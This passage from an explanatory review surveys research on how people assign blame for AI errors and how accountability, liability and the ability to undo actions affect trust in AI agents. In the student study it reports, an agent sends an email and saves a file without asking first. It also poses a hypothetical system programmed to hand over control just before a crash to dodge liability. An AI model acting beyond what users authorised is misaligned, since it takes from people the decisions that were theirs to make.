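|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% |
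| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second increased everyone's share in proportion. The third gave the deployer less than before and more than doubled the victim's share. If the loss were $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share, the victim would receive $90,000 under the first division and $75,000 under the third. Under a stricter rule called contributory negligence, which denies compensation to a victim who is even partly at fault, the victim would receive nothing in all three cases.

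Participants moved some of the AI's share of the blame to the victim or the user in 73 per cent of the 97 cases in which they had blamed the AI. Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage. The figure includes cases where participants kept the other parties' shares in proportion, on the view that a deployer should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee. If those cases don't count as leakage, the figure drops to 27 per cent. US courts commonly divide the share of someone who can't pay among the other parties in proportion to their own shares, so the lower figure is better evidence that participants actively turned against the victim or user.

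The participants answered alone online, whereas real jurors hear lawyers' arguments and deliberate together. But the result points to a problem for anyone harmed by an AI, because the more fault people assign to the machine, the more there is to reassign, and some of that may reduce the victim's compensation.

### Professionals who take advice from AI

Professionals who use AI may be blamed whether they follow its advice or reject it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended standard care, participants thought the physician less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, a physician who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. Standard care is normally a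 physician's best defence, so disagreeing with the AI may have weakened that defence. The AI's advice can also make the harm look more foreseeable, because observers know the physician had heard of an alternative.

The evidence that professionals receive extra blame for following AI is weaker, and one recent experiment suggests the opposite. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, randomly assigned 300 adults aged 18 to 35 to read one of three versions of a legal decision that turned out to be inappropriate because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. In the first, the AI only searched and organised documents. In the second, it recommended a decision that the human reviewer could inspect and change. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors before confirming the result.

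| AI's involvement | Human's responsibility, from 1 to 7 | AI's responsibility, from 1 to 7 | Trust in the AI, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.56 | 1.99 | 3.15 |
| Moderate | 4.44 | 3.22 | 3.52 |
| High | 3.87 | 4.76 | 3.73 |

The reviewer in the third version received the least blame, despite having approved a bad recommendation. Drivers who fail to take over from an automated car are treated less leniently, most likely because they have a duty to take over at any moment, while the reviewer's duties were narrower. Liu and Li changed the AI's abilities, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene all at once, so they cannot tell which of these affected the blame.

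The result also gives judges a possible motive to rely on AI. Awad and colleagues mention suspicions that judges lean on risk scores in pretrial release decisions to reduce their own responsibility if a released defendant commits a crime. Liu and Li's experiment cannot show whether judges attract extra blame simply for using AI, because it never tested a reviewer working without AI.

### Why blame is a poor guide to trust

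People blame a party for harm that has already happened, but their trust depends on what they expect it to do next. When the AI had a larger role in the bad decision, participants in Liu and Li's experiment held it more responsible, though they also trusted it slightly more. They may have assumed that a larger role meant the AI was more capable.

Mei and colleagues found that participants blamed a human supervisor more than an AI trainee. Trust in the supervisor fell considerably after the failure, but participants still trusted the supervisor more than they had trusted the AI beforehand. The same was true when the AI was a tool or a manager. For air traffic control with an AI tool, estimated trust in the human fell from 8.8 to 7.3 out of 10, and trust in the AI fell from 6.3 to 5.0.

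A weakness in a machine can lead people to blame it less for an error and also give them reason to trust it less. If an email agent cannot tell two similar project names apart, a student may think it unfair to blame the agent and instead accept the blame for not checking. But the student also has a good reason to stop letting the agent write to professors.

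## Does knowing who will answer for errors raise trust?

Knowing who will answer for errors may raise trust in an automated system, but the measured effects are small, and few experiments have varied accountability alone. The effect also depends on who is accountable. Many people say they would avoid a self-driving feature if they were liable for its crashes, so making users accountable can discourage them from using a system. It can also make them check the system's work more carefully.

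Accountability could raise trust for four reasons, which the table applies to a student's email agent.

| What accountability offers | How it might help the student | What an experiment would find if this were the reason |
|---|---|---|
| A reason to take care | The company loses money over wrong emails, so it works to prevent them | People expect fewer errors |
| Compensation | The company pays for any harm that a wrong email does | People use the agent more but expect just as many errors |
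| An explanation | Someone at the company can tell the student what went wrong | People regain more trust after an error if someone answers their questions |
| A sanction | The company pays a fine, none of which goes to the student | People want the fine even if it changes nothing for them |

Compensation reduces the student's loss from an error but, unlike greater care, doesn't make errors less likely. Suppose the agent saves the student $2 worth of time on each message, but one message in a hundred causes $300 of harm. The harm averages $3 a message, so the agent isn't worth using. If the company paid half of any loss, the student's average loss would fall to $1.50 a message, and the agent would be worth using even though it was no more accurate. In Mayer and colleagues' model, the company's promise to pay would lower the perceived risk without raising trust.

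None of the three experiments closest to this question separates these reasons. One varied who had to explain a decision, another whether a human was involved in it, and the third whether the person choosing a system had to justify the choice.

### Who gives the explanation

In a vignette experiment in China, 978 people imagined that they would soon receive a welfare payment. An AI calculated the amount, staff at the social security bureau confirmed it, and a supervisory group oversaw the process. The nine versions of the scenario differed in who had to answer to the group (the AI itself, the developers who built it, or the bureau staff who operated it) and in whether the group consisted of political leaders, experts or ordinary citizens. Each participant read three versions and rated their trust from 1 to 7.

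Trust was about 0.1 points higher when humans had to answer than when the AI did, and about 0.3 points higher when those humans were the bureau's staff rather than the developers. Participants also trusted the decision slightly more when the supervisory group was made up of citizens. The developers presumably knew most about how the AI worked, so participants who mainly wanted a technical explanation should have preferred them. Participants may have preferred the staff because the staff were easier to reach and could correct a payment.

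Somebody was accountable in every version of the story, so the experiment didn't test whether accountability raises trust compared with having none. Nothing went wrong in the story, and the researchers expect accountability to matter more after a real failure, which is plausible but untested. The effect might also be weaker outside an experiment, because people have to notice who is accountable before it can reassure them. The researchers excluded 578 of the 1,672 people they recruited for failing a check that asked who was accountable and to whom.

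In *Trust in artificial intelligence*, Orbán and Stefkovics (2025) report a survey experiment with 2,100 people in Hungary that compared automated decisions with ones that involved a human. Participants trusted decisions about medical diagnosis, hiring and transport more when a human was involved, but not decisions about financial investment. The difference was smaller among people who understood AI well, worried less about privacy or had an open personality.

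This is weak evidence about accountability, because a human brings other things to a decision. A doctor can notice something the software missed, or take a patient's fears into account. The exception for investment also suggests that accountability was not the main reason people preferred a human, because people who lose their savings have as much reason to want someone to answer for it as people who lose out on a job.

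When people know little about a system, they may judge it by the institution behind it. Li and colleagues note that people often judge strangers by cues such as profession and reputation. In the same way, a student might trust an unfamiliar agent because the university provides it. That would be reasonable if the university had tested the agent, but the student may not know whether it has.

### When the user has to answer

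The effect of accountability can depend on who is accountable. Users risk less by relying on a system if its maker has to answer for errors, and more if they have to answer for the errors themselves.

Hunsicker, König and Langer, in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, tested whether accountability changes which system people choose. Their 468 participants chose among three AI systems on behalf of an organisation, for use in medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. One system was right 95 per cent of the time but offered no insight into its decisions, one was right 85 per cent of the time and partly transparent, and one was right 75 per cent of the time and fully transparent. Half the participants read that they alone were responsible for the choice and would have to justify it. The others read that their choice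 would only contribute to a final decision and that they would not have to justify it.

The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.45 times as high among accountable participants. But Hunsicker and colleagues did not interpret this result, because it was no longer statistically significant after they excluded people who had failed a question about whether they were accountable. Accountability also had almost no correlation with trust in the chosen system (0.03). Wording had a larger effect on trust. Participants who read about accuracy rates trusted their chosen system 0.18 points more, on a five-point scale, than those who read about the equivalent error rates.

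Accountability may have had so little effect because participants risked nothing by choosing badly. Drivers, by contrast, could lose a great deal. In a consumer survey reported by The Shop, a car-industry trade magazine, 49 per cent of respondents said they would find self-driving features more stressful to use if the driver were liable for a crash, and 13 per cent said less stressful. If their car already had such features and the driver were liable, 41 per cent would rarely or never use them. Thirty-five per cent would not buy a vehicle with self-driving features if the driver were liable, while 20 per cent said liability would make no difference.

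These figures probably overstate the effect of liability, because some of the people who ruled out buying would have done so whoever was liable. In a J.D. Power survey described by Mcity, a University of Michigan research centre, 46 per cent of consumers said they probably or definitely would not ride in a fully automated vehicle. A fairer test would be to tell half the respondents that the driver was liable and the other half that the maker was, then compare their answers.

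When self-driving cars were new, Brookings' *Americans aren't sure how to feel about driverless cars* reported a survey in which 77 per cent of Americans were at least moderately concerned about drivers' legal liability. About two thirds were at least moderately concerned about driving or riding in one of the cars.

Many people also don't know who would be liable. When Policygenius asked Americans whether the driver or the manufacturer should be responsible for a crash while self-driving features were in control, they split evenly. In a YouGov poll, 46 per cent of Americans held the person in control responsible and 40 per cent the company. Only 37 per cent of Britons chose the person in control, and 23 per cent didn't know. Answers also depend on how much of the driving the car does. According to ITS Digest's *Will Liability Shift with Driverless Vehicles?*, 50 per cent thought the carmaker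 would be among the most liable parties if a driverless vehicle hit a pedestrian, but 33 per cent thought so if the car only assisted its driver. A driver who wrongly expects the maker to pay may rely on the car more than they would if they knew the law.

### Accountable users check more

Having to answer for errors can also change how carefully people use a system. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, gave participants an imperfect automated aid in a simulated flight task. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions than those who were not accountable.

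The weak effect on people choosing an AI for an organisation is consistent with this, because they made one choice between systems with known accuracy, and more effort would not have told them whether accuracy or transparency mattered more. In the flight task, participants could find the correct answer by looking at the other instruments. Accountability is therefore more likely to improve results where users can check the system's work against something else. A student who has to answer for an agent's emails can check them against the project file, but one who has asked the agent to summarise a paper in an unfamiliar language can do little except refuse to use the summary.

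The kind of accountability matters too, because people take care over whatever others will judge them on. Staff who are judged by how many cases they clear have a reason to approve an AI's recommendations without reading them.

Liability can lead professionals to follow an AI against their own judgement. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked US adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who expects this has a reason to act on the AI's warnings even when they look like false alarms, and patients might then have unnecessary scans. An observer who recorded only how often the radiologist followed the AI could mistake this fear of being sued for trust.

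### Who answers for an AI agent in 2026

Courts and regulators generally hold a business responsible for the AI it uses to deal with customers. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees, after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The chatbot had said that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount afterwards, but Air Canada refused the discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

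Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to another page of its website, which gave the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it awarded the customer compensation without anyone having to find out why the chatbot made the mistake.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) puts more of the responsibility on users. Burgess relies on Promise Theory, which treats a system as many independent parts that can each make promises only about their own behaviour. Whoever receives a result decides whether to accept it. For example, an agent's software doesn't have to act on its language model's recommendations, and a person doesn't have to use the agent. Burgess concludes that an agent's owner is ultimately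 responsible for it, and that the end user has the final responsibility for using the service at all.

The argument is more convincing about who could have stopped an error than about who should pay for it. Being free to refuse a result is little use to someone who can't tell it is wrong. Moffatt was the last person to accept the chatbot's answer, but the airline was much better placed to know it was false. Burgess also expects agents to shield end users from harm, so the principle doesn't settle a dispute between an owner and a user.

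UK regulators have taken a position close to the tribunal's. In November 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* on what it expects of firms that develop or deploy agents. The firms' regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The Competition and Markets Authority had published guidance in March on how businesses that use agents can comply with consumer law, the law firm TLT reports. The authority expects these businesses to have people regularly review how their agents handle prices, refunds and complaints, and to fix problems promptly, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*.

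It is harder to say who is responsible for a personal agent, because it acts for a customer rather than a business. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four UK regulators, outlines how existing law applies to such agents in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). But existing law may leave much of the responsibility with the user. Jonathan Armstrong, a partner at the law firm Punter Southall, expects people to be liable in most cases for the AI they use, even when it surprises them.

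Armstrong was commenting on a survey of 2,000 UK adults by the research company Censuswide. TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’* reports that about one in seven feared AI agents could get them into legal trouble, and that many would blame the agent's designer rather than accept responsibility. That fear was more common among people aged 18 to 24, at 21 per cent, according to InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026).

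But fear of liability can't explain most of the reluctance in the survey. While 14 per cent feared legal trouble, 34 per cent would not give an agent any control over their lives. Even if everyone who feared legal trouble also refused to give up control, they would make up only about two fifths of those who refused. The most popular arrangement, chosen by 27 per cent, was for the AI to prepare actions and wait for approval. That suits people who worry about liability, but also people who expect the agent to make mistakes.

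Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that the law is poorly prepared for agents. Courts usually look for someone who caused the harm by breaching a duty. An agent's action may depend on its training data, its design and the information it encounters while running, and no single party fully controls any of these. The agent may also act too fast for anyone to intervene. Medsker and Virmani add that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive and that meaningful enforcement of its AI Act has been delayed until 2027–2028.

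Existing law already holds someone responsible for some of the errors agents make, so "vacuum" is too strong a word for the whole problem. The Air Canada case was simple because the customer had dealt with only one company, and many disputes over agents will be like that. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, also makes the makers of defective software liable for injuries, damaged property and lost personal data without proof of negligence. The gap is wider for people who lose only money, whom the directive doesn't cover, and for harm caused by several companies' agents working together.

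### Carmakers that accept liability

The rules for automated vehicles divide responsibility more clearly. If a car only assists its driver, the driver generally remains responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, makes a company answerable for how an approved car drives itself. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while the self-driving feature is on, but must take over when the car signals them to. Under an earlier Act, the insurer compensates victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove a fault in the software. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send the maker a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

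Some carmakers have offered to accept liability without waiting for the law. They expect to pay very little because they think the technology will make crashes rare, according to Skadden's *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless* (2019). If they are right, the offer costs a maker of safe cars much less than a maker of unsafe ones, so buyers can treat it as some evidence that the cars are safe.

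A carmaker's offer to accept liability for crashes can give buyers good reason to trust its cars more, even if they never need the compensation, because the offer costs less for a maker whose cars are safer. Suppose each car drives 10,000 miles a year and a crash costs $100,000. Accepting liability would cost a maker an average of $100 per car each year if its cars cause a crash every ten million miles, and $1,000 if they cause one every million miles. If buyers will pay $300 a year more for a car whose maker accepts liability, only the maker with the safer cars gains by offering it.

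A maker's offer to accept liability says less about how safe its system is if the maker can avoid paying. A company might accept liability only when its system was "in control", and program the system to hand over to the driver a second before a crash. It might also have too little money to pay for many crashes, so the promise would cost an unsafe maker less than the damage its system caused.

### When the accountable person has little control

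A serious objection to accountability is that a named human may reassure people without being able to prevent errors. A 2016 Tesla video opened with a statement that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, early enough to stop, but Uber had disabled its automatic braking and was relying on the operator. Prosecutors did not charge the company but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator could have braked by watching the road, but Uber's decision to disable automatic braking meant that a moment's inattention could be fatal. Such a person can become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who is blamed for the failure of a system over which they had limited control.

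The same concern applies to the Chinese welfare experiment, in which participants were most trusting when the bureau's staff had to answer for the AI. The story did not mention whether the staff had the time or information to spot a wrong payment. If the AI gets 50 of every 1,000 payments wrong and the staff catch five of those, the error rate falls only from 5 to 4.5 per cent, which justifies very little extra trust. Catching 40 would cut the rate to 1 per cent and justify much more.

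A named person's lack of control over the system matters most when people take the name as a sign of fewer errors. It matters less when they want compensation, because an insurer can pay for a crash without controlling the car. It also matters less when they want an explanation, as long as the person who answers can get the relevant records. A junior employee who can only read out an apology can't provide compensation or an explanation.

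Regulators can partly meet the objection by holding people accountable who have the authority to change the system. A senior manager at a financial firm can't check each of an agent's decisions, but can limit what it may do, pay for more testing or withdraw it. Naming the manager should therefore reassure customers more than naming a clerk who approves hundreds of the agent's decisions a day. An experiment could test this by varying the named person's power to overrule or withdraw the agent. If trust rose just as much when the person had no such power, people would be trusting the agent more than the accountability justified.

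## Do people hand over more when errors can be undone?

People usually prefer systems that let them check, change or reverse what they do, but researchers have seldom tested whether the ability to undo errors alone makes people hand over more. In the closest comparison, people trusted a medication system slightly more when they could undo its records than when it was fully automatic, but not significantly more than when they had to confirm each record first. Most other evidence concerns control before an action takes effect. Some of it suggests that people want a say even when this would correct few errors.

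### Preview, override, undo and appeal

The table shows several kinds of control a student could have over errors. The first three rows concern the student's own email agent, and the last concerns a university's AI system that has refused the student a deadline extension.

| Control | When it works | What the student has to do | What the student depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | Before the agent sends a message | Read each draft | Their own attention |
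| Override | While the agent is working | Watch, and stop it in time | The agent working slowly enough to follow |
| Undo | After the agent has acted | Notice the error while it is still reversible | Finding out about the error |
| Appeal | After the system has decided | Ask a person to look again | The reviewer's judgement and independence |

A preview can make trust more accurate, because the student sees what the agent gets right and wrong. An override may reassure the student more than it protects them if the agent works too fast for anyone to follow. Undo lowers the risk of using the agent but doesn't make the agent more dependable. With an appeal, the student must also trust the reviewer, and gains little if they expect the reviewer to repeat the computer's answer.

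Undoing an agent's errors can take less time than previewing all its work, but the user has to find the errors first. Suppose an agent writes 100 messages and gets five wrong. Reading every draft for a minute takes 100 minutes, while reversing five errors at two minutes each takes ten. If the user notices only two of the errors, the other three stand. Someone who relies on undo without checking anything may therefore be trusting the agent too much.

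### Five tasks for one agent

Pochampally and colleagues had each of their 20 students give OpenClaw the same five tasks in the same order, including the email to a professor. All the students had used chatbots, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. The sessions lasted about 45 minutes and used made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

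| Task | Success | Trust | Wanting the agent to ask first | Wanting to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

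Students trusted the agent least with the email, and that was also the task where they most wanted it to ask first. Higher stakes alone do not explain this, because the file check scored close to the low-stakes tasks even though a student could lose their grade by submitting the wrong file. Students' wish to check the result did not differ significantly between tasks, so the email stood out for their wish to be consulted beforehand.

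Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students withdrew trust because the email was both irreversible and visible to someone else. A student might mind an unapproved email because they can't take it back or because a professor will judge them by it, and the experiment can't separate these reasons. The agent also sent the email itself, whereas in the file check it only named a file and the student could still decide what to submit. The researchers label both tasks irreversible in their task list, so that label alone can't explain the large gap between them. The gap fits better with the difference between giving advice and acting on it.

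The quality of the work may also have affected trust. Students rated the email's success more than a point below the file check's, and it is reasonable to trust an agent less when it does a task less well. The fixed order is another problem, because the email always came second, when students had seen the agent complete only one task. Every student also used a version of OpenClaw that sent the email without showing it first. Some of the low trust may have been a reaction to that design, and a preview might have prevented it.

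Because the study covered only 20 students from one university, it supports a narrower conclusion, which Pochampally and colleagues also draw, that high stakes alone are not enough to make people want an agent to ask for approval. They propose an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility separately while keeping the stakes the same. For instance, an agent could permanently delete a private file, which nobody else would see, or edit a shared document with a saved history, which others would see but the student could undo.

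### Delegation regret

The students' comments led Pochampally and colleagues to propose the idea of delegation regret, which is a user's regret that an agent took an action they would not have authorised. It differs from disappointment with an error because users can feel it even when the agent did the action well.

All 20 students objected to the agent sending the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One thought the agent had done a good job but that it was risky to let it send the email unchecked. Another had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought that "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". When asked about safeguards at the end, 15 students wanted better previews and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts.

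Regret and fear of error sometimes overlap in the comments. The student who wanted a guardrail said they might have wanted to add or leave out some detail, which is a concern about what the email said. They had authorised the agent to send it, but without knowing the exact words. A preview would have let them approve the actual message.

People seem able to regret delegating a task even when the agent's action can be undone. In the schedule task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file in their folder without telling them. They could delete the file, so they were probably objecting to not being told. An undo button would not fully resolve that complaint, because people have to know what the agent did before they can decide whether to reverse it.

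Pochampally and colleagues inferred regret from comments and from the high rating for wanting approval, rather than measuring it directly. But a student can want approval next time without regretting what happened this time. A follow-up could ask students whether they would take back a message they thought was good, then give them the chance to do so.

### Confirming a record or undoing it

In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*, You and Zhou (2026) compared three versions of a prototype that recognises medicines and records when people take them. One version asked the user to confirm each record before saving it. Another saved the record automatically and then offered an undo option. The third was fully automatic and offered neither confirmation nor undo.

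Participants tried all three versions in three situations: taking medicine on time, responding to a reminder about a late dose, and picking up the wrong medicine. They used placebos or empty containers. Of the 53 people who filled in questionnaires, 32 completed all three versions, and 27 of those answered every question about trust and control. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, followed by the number of people who ranked each version first.

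| Measure | Confirm first | Undo afterwards | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and reliance | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| Autonomy and control | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Safety and reassurance | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
| Overall satisfaction | 4.06 | 4.31 | 3.22 |
| Feeling interrupted | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |
| Ranked first | 12 people | 17 people | 3 people |

People trusted the undo version significantly more than the fully automatic one, though the difference was only 0.28 points. The confirmation and undo versions did not differ significantly in trust, satisfaction or preference. People still felt interrupted by the undo version, perhaps because they had to read and respond to the offer to undo. They felt least interrupted by the fully automatic version, but few preferred it.

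The versions differed in more than whether users could undo errors. The fully automatic one also started the recognition process by itself, whereas the other two waited for the user. Some people may have disliked the automatic start more than the missing undo option. The large difference in control ratings partly reflects the questionnaire, which asked whether people could confirm decisions beforehand and undo them easily. The fully automatic version allowed neither, so it was bound to score poorly. Trust is the more informative measure, and it differed only slightly.

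Undo also applied only to the record. If the system logs a dose the user hasn't taken, the user can correct the log and still take it, but correcting the log doesn't help someone who has swallowed the wrong pill. Participants knew they were not taking real medicine, so we can't tell from their ratings how much a reversible record reassures someone who faces an irreversible mistake.

Some people prefer less control. In interviews with 11 older adults, five preferred the fully automatic version, three preferred the one with undo and three preferred the one that asked for confirmation. Those who favoured full automation mentioned poor memory, weak eyesight, trembling hands and small buttons. For them, each request to confirm was another task that could go wrong. Some still wanted to approve exceptions, such as a change of prescription or a possible wrong medicine. People who preferred confirmation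 worried more about automatic recording and where their data went, which an undo button might not address.

An undo option is less useful to people who would struggle to notice an error or reverse it in time. They may also be the people who most need the system's help. A relative or carer could check the records for them, but they would then depend on that person as well as on the system.

### Following a faulty robot

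An earlier experiment suggests that reversibility can affect what people do even when trust does not. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), people interacted with a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily and made several unusual requests. The faults affected how reliable and trustworthy people thought the robot was, but did not substantially change whether they did as it asked. Their compliance did depend on the kind of request, including whether its effects could be undone.

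This fits Mayer and colleagues' model, in which a fall in perceived risk can increase reliance without any rise in trust.

But people may have refused irrevocable requests because those requests were also more harmful. *Faulty Robot HRI Study*, a write-up of a replication, describes the original result as less cooperation when a task was "irrevocable or possibly harmful". A better test would give all participants the same request and tell only half of them that they could reverse its effects.

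### A small say over a forecast

People will also hand over more if they can adjust a system's work before it is final. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to predict the percentile ranks of 20 high-school students on a maths test. Participants could base their bonus on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

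When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32 per cent chose to use it. The share was 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and 73 per cent when they could completely overrule ten of the 20 forecasts.

A second experiment, with 816 people, reduced the permitted adjustment. Among people who could not change the model's forecasts, 47 per cent chose to use the model. The share was 71 per cent among those who could change the forecasts by ten percentiles, 71 per cent for five percentiles and 68 per cent for two. The size of the permitted adjustment made almost no difference, as long as people could make one.

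A wish to correct errors does not easily explain the preference, given the two-percentile limit. Moving every forecast two percentiles in the right direction would reduce the model's average error only from 17.5 to 15.5 percentiles, and both averages earned the same 20-cent bonus. People may not have worked this out, but if they mainly wanted to correct errors, more of them should have chosen the model with a ten-percentile limit than with a two-percentile limit.

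Control also seemed to improve people's opinion of the model. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts, learned how accurate they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round, 30 per cent chose to use the model without adjustments in the second, compared with 12 per cent of those who could not. However, those who could not adjust the forecasts had made none of their own in the first round, so they had no chance to learn how poor their own judgement was.

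People forecast less accurately when they had too much freedom to adjust the model's forecasts. In the second round, those who adjusted them as much as they liked were wrong by an average of 20.25 percentiles. Those limited to changes of ten percentiles were wrong by 17.90, about the same as people who left the model alone. People who ignored the model did worst, at 24.50. Allowing limited changes may therefore be worthwhile if it stops people from rejecting a model that forecasts better than they do, even though some of their changes make its forecasts worse.

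These experiments are only indirect evidence about undo, because nobody in them could reverse a forecast after seeing the result. Adjusting a forecast is most like editing an email agent's draft. The effect also occurs with human advisers. In another experiment, letting people adjust forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share who chose another person's from 21 to 41 per cent. People seem to want some control over any adviser they know to be imperfect.

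### What an appeal is for

When an employer or government delegates decisions on job or permit applications to a machine, the applicants do not make that choice and can only accept or challenge the result. Two conjoint experiments show that people prefer systems that allow a challenge.

For *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Participants chose between pairs of systems for processing work visas or local parking permits. The parking systems gave officials either limited or large discretion over who received a permit. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose eight times between hiring systems that might evaluate them.

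The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people chose a system. For the job seekers, greater accuracy means wrongly rejecting 10 per cent of qualified applicants instead of 30 per cent, and human involvement means a person decides with help from AI instead of AI deciding alone. For the permits, greater accuracy means 99 per cent correct decisions instead of 80 per cent, and human involvement means an official makes 75 per cent of the decision instead of none.

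| Feature | Hiring | Work visa | Parking, limited discretion | Parking, large discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | 16 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Greater accuracy | 29 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| Human involvement | 27 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Being able to appeal made a system more attractive in every case. In the permit experiment, it mattered more than having an official make most of the decision. When officials had large discretion over parking permits, it mattered about as much as raising accuracy from 80 to 99 per cent. Horvath said in University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* that people are willing to go without heavy human supervision if the technology works. The value they placed on appeals suggests they still want a way to contest its decisions.

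Human involvement mattered far more to the job seekers than to participants in the permit experiment. The job seekers were being judged themselves, and a person had the final say. The permit experiment varied an official's percentage share of the decision, which is harder to picture, and most of its participants would never apply for a visa to their own country.

Wang and colleagues also tested why people value an appeal. If people value it as a way to correct mistakes, they should value it more when a system makes more of them. Suppose 100 qualified people apply and appeals reverse half of the wrongful rejections. Appeals would help five people if the system wrongly rejected ten, and 15 if it wrongly rejected 30. An applicant who cared only about correcting errors should therefore value an appeal against the worse system about three times as much.

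The job seekers valued an appeal about as much when the error rate was 30 per cent as when it was 10 per cent, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points. Before examining the data, Wang and colleagues had decided to treat a change of up to five points as negligible, and the result also met a stricter limit of three points. The option to request a human evaluation from the start also had almost the same value at both error rates.

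One explanation comes from research on procedural justice, the study of whether people think a decision-making process is fair. People may value an appeal because it treats them as someone whose case deserves a hearing, whatever the outcome. They may also want somebody to answer for the decision, apart from wanting it reversed. Either motive would apply even if the system were accurate.

The result does not rule out error correction entirely. Participants read that an appeal was available but not how often appeals succeeded. They may have expected a system with many errors to have a poor appeals process too, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer errors than stated. Some may have counted the good features in each column without considering how they worked together. An experiment could test these possibilities by stating how many wrongful rejections the appeal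 reverses and how long it takes.

The experiments also presented appeals as having no downside. A real applicant might wait weeks for an answer, by which time the job could have gone to someone else. And because participants had to choose one of two systems each time, their choices show only which system they disliked less, not whether being able to appeal would persuade someone who rejects automated hiring to accept it.

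### The drawback of keeping options open

People want to be able to change their minds, but the option can make them less happy with what they have. For *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to print photographs. Each student made two prints that meant something to them and had to give one up. Some could swap the prints over the next few days, while others had to make a final choice.

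Students who could not swap grew fonder of the print they had kept than students who could. The difference remained after the chance to swap had expired, although by then it was only marginally significant. Gilbert and Ebert asked other students to predict their own feelings, and these students did not expect the option to swap to make any difference.

Students might have chosen more carefully when they knew the choice was final, so in a second experiment people chose between two art posters before learning whether they could swap. Fifteen minutes later, those with a final choice ranked their poster an average of 0.71 places higher among nine posters than they had before, while those who had a month to swap ranked it 0.07 places lower. When another group read about the two versions, most wanted to be in the one that allowed a swap.

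Gilbert and Ebert explain that people make the best of what they can't change, for example by paying more attention to its good points, but keep looking for faults while change is still possible. The samples were small, with 25 students living with the photograph they chose and 29 with the poster they chose, but the explanation is plausible for matters of taste. A student whose agent offers to redo a weekly schedule at any time might keep wondering whether another version would be better.

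People in the medication study were more satisfied with undo than with full automation, but this may not conflict with Gilbert and Ebert's finding. The medication participants were rating a system they had just tried, while Gilbert and Ebert's students were rating something they had chosen and would keep. Someone can be pleased that a system offers undo and still be less satisfied with a particular result. To test this, researchers would need to ask about the system and the result separately, and ask again after the chance to undo had passed.

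Being less content with a choice that can be undone may also be useful when the result can be wrong as well as disappointing. If a student's agent sends an email about the wrong project and the student can't take it back, they might persuade themselves that it did no harm and keep trusting the agent more than they should. A student who can still correct the mistake has a reason to keep looking for it.

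## Which actions of an AI agent can really be undone?

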